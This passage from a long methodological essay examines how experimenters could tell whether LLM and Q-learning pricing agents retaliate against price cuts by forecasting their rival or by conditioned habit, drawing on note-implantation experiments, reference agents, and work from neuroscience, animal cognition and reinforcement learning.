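Trial and error within the prompt is harder to rule out. A model could notice that its profits were higher after it charged 1.40 and charge 1.40 again, much as a Q-learner would, without forecasting its rival's behavior. An experimenter could check for this by changing the model's goal to current profit just before the final decision. A planner would stop retaliating at once, but a model that only repeats what was profitable before would have no reason to stop.

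### Planting plans in the notes

Fish and colleagues edited their agents' notes using a method they call implantation. They began with the plans from 42 sessions with GPT-4. Of the 88,419 sentences in those plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all as something to avoid. Fish and colleagues picked three of these 239 sentences, one of which advises against "drastic drops in our price". They then reset each session to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with one of the three sentences, and let the agent choose a price again. They did this for every combination of the three sentences, 42 sessions, two agents and 12 periods, which gave 3,024 cases.

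The new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the original ones. Fish and colleagues put this increase at about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, and it is a little under a tenth of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. When they repeated the experiment with four sentences that recommended undercutting, prices fell by 0.038 across 4,032 cases.

Each time Fish and colleagues replaced the agent's plan, they also erased its other notes, called "insights", in case these contradicted the new plan. They compared the results with the original sessions, so the change of 0.039 combines the effects of adding a worry about price wars, removing the old plan and removing the insights. But both experiments involved the same erasure, and prices moved in opposite directions, so the difference of 0.077 between them is good evidence that the content of the planted sentences mattered.

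| Prompt | Price-war worry planted | Undercutting plan planted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the profit goal | +0.020 | −0.050 | 0.070 |
| Mentions undercutting | +0.058 | −0.025 | 0.083 |
| Both together | +0.039 | −0.038 | 0.077 |

Under the profit-goal prompt, the worry had a smaller effect than the undercutting plan. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. Erasing the old notes could also explain the pattern. If the two kinds of sentence change prices by equal amounts in opposite directions, the erasure lowered prices by 0.015 under the profit-goal prompt and raised them by about as much under the other. This would be expected if the old notes had encouraged high prices under the profit-goal prompt and undercutting under the other. Replacing the notes with a neutral sentence would measure the effect of the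 erasure alone.

The experiment shows that notes can influence prices, but not that the agent forecasts its rival. All three planted worries amount to advice against sharp price cuts or constant undercutting, so an agent could charge more just by following the advice. Fish and colleagues also planted them only in periods 2 to 13 and forced no price cuts, so they measured the general level of prices, not retaliation.

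It would be better to plant a plan that gives a fact about the rival and leaves the decision to the agent. One version could state that the rival returns to 1.925 whenever the agent answers a cut with 1.40, and another that the rival stays at 1.66 after the same response. Neither recommends a price. After a forced cut, a planner that believed the planted plan should answer with 1.40 under the first version and accept the cut under the second. The experimenter could also plant a claim that contradicts the price record, to see which the agent relies on.

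### Writing about price wars and fighting them

A planted note can change an agent's price even if the notes it writes for itself do not explain its behavior. The replication in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, which used DeepSeek-V3.1, found a mismatch between what agents wrote and how they priced. Its agents wrote 1,610 sentences about price wars. Of those about avoiding a price war, 73.5 percent came from agents with the profit-goal prompt. Yet these agents followed their rivals' prices less closely, with a coefficient of 0.077 on the rival's previous price, compared with 0.165 for agents whose prompt mentioned undercutting. With GPT-4, Fish and colleagues had found that the profit-goal agents both wrote more about price wars and followed their rivals more closely. Neither coefficient proves retaliation, but the relationship between what agents wrote and how they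 priced differed between the two models.

Tran and Yu made a more direct comparison by counting how often agents mentioned price wars or retaliation, then checking whether they retaliated against forced price cuts. Mistral-7B mentioned price wars or retaliation in 9 percent of its responses but hardly reacted to forced cuts. Qwen3-32B almost never mentioned them, yet it followed cuts much further. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46 percent of its responses and was the only prompted model in the pricing game that both talked about price wars and clearly retaliated.

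The rules an agent writes down are no better a guide to its behavior than the worries it writes down. Tran and Yu found a rule to match a rival's lower price in 6 of 40 final plans by gpt-oss-20b and 2 of 32 by gpt-oss-120b, but neither model matched price cuts when tested. Most of these rules covered prices near the Nash price, where matching is close to the best response anyway.

GPT-5.2's plans and behavior agree. This could mean that the model follows its written rule, or that the rule only describes what the model would do without it. The rule alone is not enough to make the model match price cuts in full, because it stopped doing so once its goal was current profit, even with the rule still in its notes. Tran and Yu did not run GPT-5.2 in the pricing game without its notes, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the model's contribution from the notes' contribution.

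Their cloning method could separate the two. The experimenter would keep the long-run goal and the price record, delete only the matching rule from the rival's notes, and force the same price cut. If GPT-5.2 still matched the cut, the rule would not be necessary for matching either. The experimenter could then replace the rule with a false report that earlier matching had failed to bring the other firm's price back up. If the model stopped matching, its retaliation would depend on what it believed matching could achieve.

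## Checking the tests on agents whose workings are known

Every test so far assumes that opponent-modeling and conditioned retaliation lead to different prices under the right conditions. An experimenter can check this by running each test on agents built to differ in this way before using it on an agent of unknown design. The check needs at least three reference agents: one that follows a fixed retaliation rule, one that maximizes current profit, and one that plans using an explicit model of its rival, which it revises as it plays.

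Experimenters also need reference agents, whose true types are known, to measure how often a test is wrong. Suppose one pricing agent in ten is a planner, and a test flags 90 percent of planners and 10 percent of other agents. Out of 100 agents, it flags nine planners and nine others, so a flagged agent has only a 50 percent chance of being a planner.

The reference agents should charge the same prices in ordinary play, as the threshold rule and the planner did in the earlier example. Otherwise the test might sort them by price level alone. Testing these agents also shows how long a test must run to distinguish a fixed rule from a planner as slow to give up as the one in that example.

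### Punishers written by hand

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their two hand-written rules against a scripted rival that cut to the lowest available price for five periods and then returned to the high price. The forgiving rule charged the Nash price for exactly five periods, and the grim trigger never returned to the high price. Both rules therefore work as punishments when written in the table format that the Q-learners use.

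The same rules could also show how well other tests detect punishment. Suppose two copies of the forgiving rule play each other and the experimenter forces one to cut its price. The other responds with the Nash price, and the two then take turns charging it forever. Each earns about 0.24 per period instead of 0.34, so the cut is unprofitable, but prices never recover. An experimenter who expected high prices to return after punishment would fail to recognize the punishment here.

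The matching-price rule from the discussion of price rises causes the opposite problem. Under it, prices return to 1.78 from all 225 situations, after rises as well as cuts, so the pair looks like drift on those two checks. Yet at a discount factor of 0.95, no undercutting plan earns more against this rule than staying at 1.78. Of the checks that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran on their Q-learners, only the search for the most profitable plan would identify this pair as enforcing its price.

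### Language models told to punish

Tran and Yu tested their method on language models instructed to punish. They told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and to answer a clear price cut with one period at the Nash price. When they forced one agent to cut its price to the one-period best response, its rival lowered its own price by 1.72 per unit of the cut, and the agent that cut first lost the equivalent of 2.19 periods of Nash profit. The method can therefore detect a strong punisher.

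Tran and Yu ran a similar check in their trading market, where traders privately learn what an asset is worth and collude by ordering less of it than they would under competition. Each trader had instructions to order 0.35 times the asset's value, and to order the full value if the other had recently exceeded its share by a set margin. When Tran and Yu forced one Qwen3-8B trader to order more, the other raised its order by 0.34 per unit of value. With GPT-5.4-nano traders, the increase was 0.58.

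The method failed when the traders could see only the total of all orders, which included random orders from outsiders. The traders were now told to punish whenever the total exceeded the agreed amount by one standard deviation of the random orders. The random orders alone push the total past this threshold in about 16 percent of periods. By the market's formulas, a real deviation raises the chance only to 25 or 41 percent, depending on the asset's value. The traders therefore kept punishing each other when no one had deviated, and their combined orders averaged 0.97 per unit of value instead of the agreed 0.70. Their response to a forced deviation was 0.06, with a margin of error of 0.08, so the test could not distinguish them from traders that never punish.

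This failure affects how to read the results for traders without such instructions. Tran and Yu ran 140 tests on them and found a significant response in two, about what chance would produce. But in 116 of those tests the traders saw only total orders, so the tests might have missed even a punisher. The other 24 are better evidence, because the traders saw each other's orders and a typical test could detect a response of 0.06 to a best-response deviation. Nineteen of the 24 ruled out a response as large as the instructed traders'. A pricing experiment that hid the rival's price and added random swings in demand would probably have the same problem as the 116 tests.

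### The missing planner

An instructed model that obeys its rule is a conditioned retaliator by design. If a test detects it, the test can find punishment, but a planner that expected retaliation to be profitable would produce the same result. Tran and Yu's versions instructed to maximize current profit are a second kind of reference agent, although they may not actually do so. No published pricing study appears to have run these tests on a planner with an explicit, revisable model of its rival.

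The closest work is outside pricing. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) describes training a small language model on games against opponents of known types, including Q-learners and players that reason about the other player's reasoning. Some of the training answers gave only the best reply, while others also gave the opponent's type and next move. This helps separate predicting an opponent from playing well against it, but only the opponents' workings are known, not those of the model under test.

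*RevengeBench* (2026) includes a check that pricing experiments could adopt. In one condition, a language model receives its opponent's code. If even that doesn't improve the model's results, the game cannot test opponent modeling. A rival that always charges the Nash price would fail this check, because a copying rule already earns the maximum possible profit against it. Frozen Q-learners would pass easily, because they leave so much profit to exploit.

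In the reinforcement learning paper *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) gave known planners a test of this kind, though with no rival agent. They used a small grid with an exit at each end. One exit gave a reward of 4 and the other a reward of 2, so agents learned to head for the first. The researchers then cut the first exit's reward to 1 and let the agents experience the change only from starting points close to that exit. Finally, they started the agents in the middle. A planner should head straight for the other exit, while a model-free learner must first relearn the value of every step along the way.

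The test sorted all the clearest cases correctly. Its score counts training steps, each weighted by how often the agent still failed to reach the better exit in time. An agent with a learned map of the grid and thorough planning switched to the better exit at once and scored zero, even when it had learned its map slowly. Q-learning scored about 39,500, and Sarsa, a related model-free method, scored 14,900.

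Agents with weaker planning were harder to classify. One kept an accurate map but used it to update only one value at each step. When its observations also included irrelevant information, it scored 15,700, slightly worse than Sarsa without that information. Another predicted where it would be five steps later if it kept to its usual behavior, and scored 34,800. A pricing agent could make the same mistake by forecasting its rival's next five prices assuming that its own pricing will not change. It would have an opponent model, but one of little help in choosing a new response.

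More advanced systems show the same weakness. MuZero, which plans with a learned model and has reached top scores on Atari games, adapted faster than Sarsa in a driving task but fell well short of an ideal planner. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) found that two other systems with learned models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) improved such systems by using separate models for different parts of the environment. A pricing agent that fails to adapt may therefore still have a model of its rival but update it badly.

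The grid test has a direct pricing version. Suppose an agent has learned that its rival ends a price cut after the agent charges 1.20. The experimenter starts many short sessions in the middle of a price war, with the agent's last price at 1.20 and the rival's at 1.66, but the rival no longer ends its cut. Each session stops before the agent can return to 1.925. The experimenter then puts both firms back at 1.925 and has the rival cut to 1.66. A planner should accept the cut, because it has learned that charging 1.20 no longer ends it. A Q-learner that kept learning throughout should still charge 1.20, because it has not revisited the row of its table for the state in which price wars begin.

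### How habit can imitate planning

Neuroscientists have already had to deal with a test that habits could pass. The two-step task described earlier comes from *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011). Seventeen people each made about 200 first choices between A and B. Choosing A led to situation *a* 70 percent of the time, and choosing B led to situation *b* equally often. The chances of a reward in each situation slowly changed during the task.

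After choosing A, landing in *b* and receiving a reward, a simple habit learner tends to repeat A, while a planner tends to switch to B, which is more likely to lead to *b*. In the typical person, the habit component had a weight of 61 percent.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, built habit learners that behave like the planner. They used a simplified version of the task in which each choice led to its usual situation 80 percent of the time. One situation gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the two swapped every 50 trials. One of the learners treated the last trial's result as a cue and learned four responses by trial and error:

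| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| Reward in *b* | B |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| No reward in *b* | A |

If this learner chooses A, lands in *b* and receives a reward, it chooses B next, as the planner would. But it never predicts where B leads. It has only learned that after a reward in *b*, choosing B tends to bring another reward, which remains true whichever situation is currently better. The standard analysis would class it as a planner.

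This learner can be identified because it responds only to the last trial, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier ones. A second habit learner also takes earlier trials into account, using all past rewards to estimate which situation is currently better. If it starts from even odds, one reward in *a* raises its estimated probability that *a* is better to 80 percent, and a second raises it to about 94 percent. It then applies a fixed rule that links each situation to a choice. It behaved almost the same as the planner and earned about as much. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting a mathematical model of each to 100,000 simulated choices, but they warn that real experiments have far less data.

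A careless analysis of choices can make even the simplest habit learner look like a planner. An agent that strongly prefers the better option is likely to repeat it whatever happens next, and that option also produces more rewards after usual transitions, so an experimenter can mistake the overlap for planning. A study of ordinary pricing data could go wrong in the same way if an agent's recent success affected both when price cuts happened and how the agent responded. Forcing cuts at random times avoids this problem.

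*CogBench* (2024) uses the two-step task to score language models too, and treats a choice that reflects the last trial's situation and reward as a sign of planning. The habit learner with four responses would make such choices without planning.

### The same imitation in pricing

In pricing, the first choice is whether to fight or accept a cut, the situation is the rival's next price, and the reward is the profit that follows. The four-response learner corresponds to the rule "fight if fighting worked last time", which passes the basic memory test. The second habit learner corresponds to an agent that uses everything its rival has done to classify it as yielding or stubborn, then always fights a yielding rival and always accepts a stubborn rival's cuts. This agent would also pass the harder memory test, in which the last fight turns out differently from the earlier ones, without ever calculating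 what fighting is worth.

Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing which situation each first choice leads to. A reward in *b* then no longer reliably favors B, so a fixed link between the two stops working, whereas a planner only has to update its knowledge of where each choice leads. A later experiment, reported in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, used such reversals.

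A pricing experiment could reverse both the effect of the agent's response and the value of the result. In some blocks of periods, charging 1.40 after a cut brings the rival back to 1.925, while charging 1.55 leaves it at 1.66. In other blocks the effects are swapped. The prompt also offers a bonus, large enough to outweigh ordinary profit, for every period in which the rival charges a stated price. The best response depends on both:

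| What brings the rival back to 1.925 | Bonus when the rival charges 1.925 | Bonus when the rival charges 1.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Charging 1.40 | Charge 1.40 | Charge 1.55 |
| Charging 1.55 | Charge 1.55 | Charge 1.40 |

The agent would experience every combination except the bottom-right one, which the experimenter saves for the test. Before the test, the agent sees a few examples of how the rival now reacts, but without a bonus. A planner can combine what it knows about the rival with the new bonus and charge 1.40. An agent that has learned a separate response to each combination has none for this one. In the blocks it has seen, 1.55 was the right price after either change alone, so simple extrapolation would suggest 1.55 here too. A language model could still have a general rule that covers all four cases, but it would need to represent both the effect of its price and the result it wants.

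### Noise, sample size and advance predictions

Every test needs a control in which the experimenter changes nothing that matters, such as Tran and Yu's clones without a forced deviation. For GPT-5.4-nano, the average difference between these copies was −0.024, with a margin of error of 0.047. A real response has to be distinguishable from this noise. Tests that edit the prompt need their own control, because a language model may react to the edit itself. If the test changes the discount factor, the control could reword the goal without changing its meaning. If the test changes the history, the control could reorder some uninformative periods.

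The sample size depends on what the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about. For a training method, each training run counts as one observation, because repeated price cuts on one trained agent only measure the same policy again. Tran and Yu's main copying pair matched cuts by 1.00 per unit, with a margin of error of 0.01. But enforcement appeared in four of nine training runs, so the true share could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. An experimenter who found no planners would need to have tested agents from 29 separate training runs to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one run in ten produces a planner.

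For a finished model such as GPT-5.2, separate sessions can serve as observations, but the results apply only to that model. Several forced cuts in one session are not independent. When Tran and Yu counted each trading session as a single observation, two of the seven significant responses from instructed traders were no longer significant.

The experiment also needs enough data to show that a response is missing. Tran and Yu's estimate for Q-learners with no concern for the future, 0.23 with a margin of error of 0.41, rules out retaliation as strong as that of patient Q-learners. But these Q-learners could still be ignoring the cut or following it as a current-profit maximizer would. In a separate run with more reasoning, gpt-oss-20b followed cuts by 0.05, with a margin of error of 0.18. The 0.42 expected of a current-profit maximizer is well outside that margin, so the result rules out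 both retaliation and a normal best response. Likewise, a test can show that an agent doesn't plan only if the margin of error is small enough to exclude the smallest change that the reference planner makes in the same test.

Before collecting data, the experimenter should write down how they expect each kind of agent to behave. If six tests each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly suggesting planning, and their errors are independent, an agent that doesn't plan has a 26 percent chance of appearing to plan in at least one. The written plan should state which combination of results would count as evidence of planning. It should also give the size and timing of the price cuts, the length of each test and the reasons for excluding a session.

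It should also set in advance the rule for choosing sessions to retest. Tran and Yu picked GPT-5.2's two cartel-like sessions afterwards. They could have decided beforehand to retest every session in which both prices stayed within two cents of a level between the Nash and monopoly prices for 70 periods. They would have chosen the same two sessions, but nobody could suspect that the results had influenced the choice.

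## Which results would justify attributing instrumental reasoning

An agent reasons instrumentally if it chooses an action because it predicts the action will serve its goal. A pricing agent that retaliates instrumentally cuts its price because it predicts the cut will bring the rival's price back up. No single test can establish that an agent reasons this way, but each can support a weaker claim. Part of the dispute over Q-learners arises because "punishment" can refer to several of these claims.

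### Five claims and the evidence each needs

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each claim, and results that are easy to mistake for that evidence. Only the last is a claim of instrumental reasoning.

| Claim | Least evidence | Results that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| The agent responds to rivals | In cloned markets, a forced change in the rival's price changes the agent's price by more than the noise between undisturbed copies | High prices; prices that move together in ordinary records |
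| Its response enforces high prices | It follows a cut further than the best-response baseline, and its response alone makes cuts unprofitable, including long ones | A cut that loses money; a return to the old price |
| It tracks this particular rival | Its price depends on how this rival behaved earlier, even when the latest prices are the same | Failure or success against strangers; adaptation through retraining |
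| It predicts the effect of its own price on the rival | It makes, or acts on, correct forecasts that differ with its own price | A correct forecast that the rival's price will stay constant; notes that mention price wars |
| It chooses by that prediction | Changing only the forecast changes its price, as does changing only the goal, and both changes are in the direction that profit requires | Correct forecasts alongside a copied price; a price that changes with the discount factor alone |

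Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) argue in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* that only firms' policies, not their prices, can show whether the firms collude. They treat dependence on past prices as a necessary condition for collusion. This condition is weaker than even the first claim in the table, since Courthoud's self-punishing agents meet it without seeing their rival's prices.

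The later claims can be true of an agent even if some of the earlier ones are not. For example, a planner may base its choices on its predictions but enforce nothing, because it decides that retaliating against a price cut is not worthwhile.

Enforcement also depends on both firms, because whether a response makes a price cut unprofitable always depends partly on what the other firm does next. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso draw too sharp a contrast between deterrence, which they describe as a property of an individual agent, and what their Q-learners acquired in training, which they attribute only to the pair. A claim of enforcement should therefore name the pair, the size of the cut and how long it lasts.

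### Results that are easy to over-read

The drop and return in prices after a forced cut is the result people most often over-read. On its own, it supports only the claim that the agent responds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose that any claim about a learned mechanism should pass three checks: a comparison with random policies, removal from the training partner, and a calculation of what the best deviation would earn. These checks would prevent many mistakes about enforcement, but they cannot show that an agent predicts anything, because a hand-written grim-trigger strategy would pass all three.

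It is just as easy to read too much into failures. The collapse of rematched Q-learners shows that their policies do not transfer, but an agent that modeled its rival could fail in the same way.

GPT-5.2's behavior looks the most like instrumental reasoning, because it stopped fully matching price cuts once only current profit counted. Its retaliation therefore depends on its goal. Attributing instrumental reasoning also requires showing that its retaliation depends on its forecast, which would take an experiment that changes the forecast but not the goal. The existing result isn't enough because a rule such as "match cuts if the future matters" would also produce it.

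### The argument from joint success

Since each test has a shortcut, the best behavioral case for instrumental reasoning would come from an agent that passed several. The argument has five premises:

1. The agent stops retaliating against a rival that does not respond, but keeps retaliating against an equally unfamiliar rival that yields.
2. It adjusts its retaliation to cuts of new sizes and lengths.
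3. It changes its behavior at the discount factor that theory predicts, without retraining.
4. It follows older evidence about the rival when the latest prices are the same.
5. Only an agent that predicts its rival's reactions and chooses by those predictions would do all of this.

If an agent stops retaliating against a rival that doesn't respond, its retaliation depends on whether retaliation works, but trial and error within the prompt could produce the same behavior.

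Whether an agent adjusts its response to new price cuts is weaker evidence, because a planner may also respond equally harshly to every cut, as in Abreu's theory. This evidence helps only if the experimenter has chosen a rival and a cut for which one response is clearly the most profitable.

Varying the discount factor gives stronger evidence when the experimenter uses two rivals for which the agent's best strategy changes at different values, such as one that punishes for a single period and one that punishes forever (a grim trigger). An agent that changes strategy near the right value for each rival must be sensitive to both its own goal and the rival's likely reaction.

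If the agent acts on older evidence, that supports the claim that it tracks its rival. However, an agent that only follows the rule "fight if fighting worked last time" also passes the basic version of this test.

The fifth premise is false as it stands, because an agent could pass each test through a different shortcut. It might use trial and error against the unresponsive rival and general advice about patience when the discount factor changes. To make this harder, the experimenter can vary the history and the goal together. In the earlier memory test, a planner fights by charging 1.40 or accepts the cut by charging 1.55:

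| Evidence in the history | Future profit counts | Only current profit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting brings the rival back | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| Fighting fails | 1.55 | 1.55 |

The history should change the price by 0.15 in the first column and not at all in the second. Two separate habits with additive effects, one that lowers the price after successful fights and one that lowers it when the future matters, would not produce this pattern. The comparison needs about 14 samples for each of the four cases instead of 7, because a difference between two differences is noisier than a single difference.

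Even then, the argument shows only that planning is the most likely explanation. Suppose again that one agent in ten is a planner, and that each test passes 90 percent of planners and 10 percent of other agents. If the other agents' results on different tests are independent, an agent that passes four tests has a more than 99 percent chance of being a planner. Now suppose that one agent in twenty is a general imitator, which passes each test as often as a planner but predicts nothing. The probability falls to two-thirds, and it would stay there after fifty more tests of the same kind. The main objections to the argument concern whether such an imitator is possible and what it would look like.

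### A table for every test

A table that lists the right response to everything that could happen could imitate instrumental reasoning. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He imagined a machine that looks up each reply in a list of every conversation of limited length in which one side sounds like a sensible person. Block concluded that the machine would not be intelligent, even though it would converse as well as a person.

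Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against a frozen Q-learner, and the solution assigned one price to each of 225 situations. An agent that stored those prices would play perfectly against that rival without forecasting anything, because all the forecasting would have been done when the table was calculated.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. This reply works well for the small pricing table, whose behavior shows that it is a table as soon as the experimenter changes the rival or the discount factor. The reply works less well if the table is large enough to cover those changes.

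Thirty periods of prices give about $4 \times 10^{70}$ possible histories. Suppose the experimenter draws histories at random after the agent's design is final, and the agent responds correctly to 29 in a row. The experimenter can then be 95 percent confident that the agent would respond correctly to more than 90 percent of all such histories. No program could store that many separate responses, so the agent must be calculating them from something more compact.

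Block is right that no amount of behavior logically implies one kind of processing. In practice, the more serious alternative to instrumental reasoning is a compact rule, like the ones habit learners use to imitate planning in the two-step task.

### Reading behavior and reading minds

Researchers who study whether chimpanzees understand other minds have faced the same problem. A low-ranking chimpanzee may avoid a piece of food because it knows that a dominant one can see it, or because it has learned that dominant animals take food in front of their eyes. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, accept that chimpanzees learn regularities in behavior, but argue that adding mental states to the account explains nothing more. They think more experiments of the same type would not help, because an animal that reads minds must start from the same visible cues as one that reads only behavior.

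Much of this objection does not carry over to pricing. Opponent-modeling requires predictions of the rival's prices, and a prediction can be correct whether or not it refers to anything in the rival's mind. An agent that reads behavior well enough to predict how its rival will react to each price is already modeling its opponent. The remaining question is whether such a prediction comes between the agent's record of past prices and its next price:

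- fixed rule: rival's past prices → agent's record → agent's price;
- planner: rival's past prices → agent's record → forecast for each possible price → agent's price.

*Snipping or Editing* discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's version of this comparison for chimpanzees. It explains that the behavior-reading account seems simpler because it removes one link from the chain. But keeping that link can make many others unnecessary. If an agent faces four kinds of rival, five discount factors and six sizes of price cut, separate rules must give a response for each of the 120 combinations, while a planner needs to know how each kind of rival reacts and how to compare profits. The planning account therefore becomes the simpler one as the agent handles more untrained combinations correctly, but it has no such advantage after a single test.

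In *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind*, Povinelli and Vonk called for experiments that could show when we must assume that an animal reasons about mental states. In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, Andrews replied that their proposed experiment is open to their own criticism, and suggested studying whether animals look for explanations when another animal behaves strangely.

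A pricing agent could start a price war to find out whether its rival yields. In the earlier planner example, an agent that puts the chance of success at 0.40 loses about 0.02 on average by fighting once more. If one war would settle how the rival reacts, and the agent expects another price cut 20 periods later, the war is instead worth about 0.03 on average, because a success would also make the next war worth fighting. An agent that fights in the second case but not the first seems to value what it will learn. Programmed exploration would not normally depend on whether the agent expects another cut.

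### An agent trained on many rivals

Training could produce a general imitator without anyone intending it. For example, a developer might train a language model against thousands of rivals that react differently, change the discount factor in the prompt each time, and reward only profit. This procedure doesn't require the model to forecast how rivals will react, but the finished model, with its weights fixed, might still pass every test described so far, including those that vary the history and the goal together.

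A model reasons instrumentally if it sets its price by estimating how the rival will react and combining that estimate with its goal. Learning to do this through training doesn't make it an imitation, since people also get better at planning through experience. If the model instead recognizes a type of situation and applies a response that used to earn well in similar cases, it is not reasoning instrumentally, even if it sets the same price.

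A decision that was never part of training could separate opponent-modeling from conditioned retaliation if it depends on the same forecast of the rival's behavior. Suppose the rival has cut its price to 1.66 and will stay there for five periods unless the agent can bring it back up by charging 1.40. The experimenter offers to pay the agent for committing to charge 1.55 throughout. If this rival has yielded to 1.40 in the past, the commitment costs the agent about 0.09 in discounted profit, so it should reject any smaller payment. If the rival never yields, the agent would charge 1.55 anyway and should accept any payment.

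We would not expect a model that had only learned when to retaliate to ask for the right amount. If a model asked for the right amount with many different rivals, it would be using what it had learned about their reactions in a new calculation, and "imitation" would describe that poorly. Failure would be less informative, since the model might be able to forecast rivals' reactions but use those forecasts only to set prices.

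### Agents as systems that would adapt

Two formal approaches avoid relying on intuition about such cases. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. The mouse has a 75 percent chance of ending up on the side it chose, and the cheese has a 90 percent chance of being on the right, so going right finds the cheese 70 percent of the time. The mouse should switch to going left if the cheese is usually on the left, or if the ice usually carries the mouse to the side it didn't choose. If it switches once it knows about the change, it counts as an agent.

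Moving the cheese is like changing a pricing agent's goal, and changing the ice is like replacing its rival. The standard experiment instead forces a price cut, which changes one price but leaves the rules of the situation the same, so it does not test agency by this definition.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a frozen policy is generally not an agent, which rules out a frozen Q-learner. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced different prices in a different market. On this view, Q-learning can adapt toward profitable retaliation, but the frozen Q-table it produces does not retaliate for a purpose.

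The definition of agency is broader than instrumental reasoning. A Q-learner that keeps learning meets it, even though it makes no forecasts. Passing the test for agency would therefore not settle the last two claims in the table.

For a language model, the answer depends on whether "policy" means its fixed weights or its response to a given price cut, which can change with the history in its prompt. In *discovering agents*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the definition does not specify what a policy is, and asked whether a spinal reflex would count. One author replied that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, and suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in their own right. A language model that revised its retaliation during a session would be a good candidate for that term, unlike a frozen Q-learner.

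### When competence requires a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask when an agent's success implies that it has learned a predictive model. Their agents receive a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. Let $\lambda$ be the agent's failure rate, so that it achieves each goal at least $1-\lambda$ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one situation to another, with an error of at most

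$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\lambda)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10 percent, the error is at most 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51 steps. For an agent that can handle only two steps, the limit is 0.75, which is too large to be useful.

The proof uses choices between mutually exclusive goals. In a pricing version, the agent would choose between a bonus for winning more than $k$ of the next 20 price wars and a bonus for winning $k$ or fewer. If the rival yields 70 percent of the time, a good agent should switch to the second bonus when $k$ reaches 14. The experimenter could then recover the agent's forecast from the switch point, 14/20 = 0.70, without asking for it.

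Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a model of how their environment responds to their actions. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can make choices that reveal nothing about the probabilities of those responses.

The theorem does not apply to a frozen Q-learner, which cannot accept a new goal, but the Q-learner's table may still contain information about the rival. An outsider who knew the profit formula could often work out the rival's next price from a fully accurate table. The Q-learner never makes this calculation, and many of its off-path entries are too inaccurate for an outsider to make it.

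The theorem is more useful for the model trained on many rivals. If that model can handle enough multi-step goals against a rival, its policy must contain information about how the rival reacts. Richens and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. A new rival is such a change. But Richens and colleagues state explicitly that their theorem proves only that the agent has a predictive model, not that it plans with it. The theorem could therefore support the claim that an agent has predictive knowledge of its rival, but not the claim that it uses that knowledge to choose its prices.

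The original proof also assumes that the agent can see its whole environment, but a language-model rival may keep private notes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly visible environments and less general agents. The agent may not need to be perfectly consistent either. In experiments with 20 situations and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered models that were accurate on average from agents that failed some goals completely.

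Beliefs that an observer fits to behavior afterwards are much weaker evidence. Leonard Savage showed that an observer can describe any agent with sufficiently consistent choices as maximizing some goal under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that this may be possible even for an agent that acts at random. Likewise, an observer could describe a threshold rule that fights a stubborn rival forever as a planner that always expects the next price war to succeed. The experimenter therefore has to use the evidence the agent has seen to predict its choices before observing them.

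### The case for ignoring mechanism

Some economists reject the question of whether pricing algorithms reason instrumentally. In a 2022 paper, den Boer and colleagues call a strategy a human interpretation of what an algorithm does, and write that algorithms are "simply doing what they are programmed to do". They would rather ask whether a firm would want to use the algorithm at all. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso follow them in holding that algorithms are "neither tempted nor deterred".

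Q-learning does badly by that standard. Den Boer and colleagues compared it with Exp3, a standard method that gradually favors prices that have earned more and keeps no record of the rival's prices. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each had a discounted-profit index of 0.49. When one firm switched to Exp3, its index rose to 0.62 and the remaining Q-learner's fell to 0.26.

Nothing in the evidence requires an algorithm to feel temptation. But searching through a rival's possible reactions is a different computation from looking up a stored price, even though both kinds of program do what their programmers made them do. That difference remains when the programs are described without psychological terms.

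Den Boer and colleagues expect that a dangerous algorithm, one able to collude and still perform well against other rivals, would need a collusive part, a competitive part and a way of switching between them. To switch well, it would have to discover how its rival responds to its prices and allow for the rival drawing conclusions from those prices too, which is close to opponent-modeling. They advise competition authorities to look for such structures in the code, but a language model has no separate parts that an inspector could simply read, so authorities would have to rely largely on behavioral tests.

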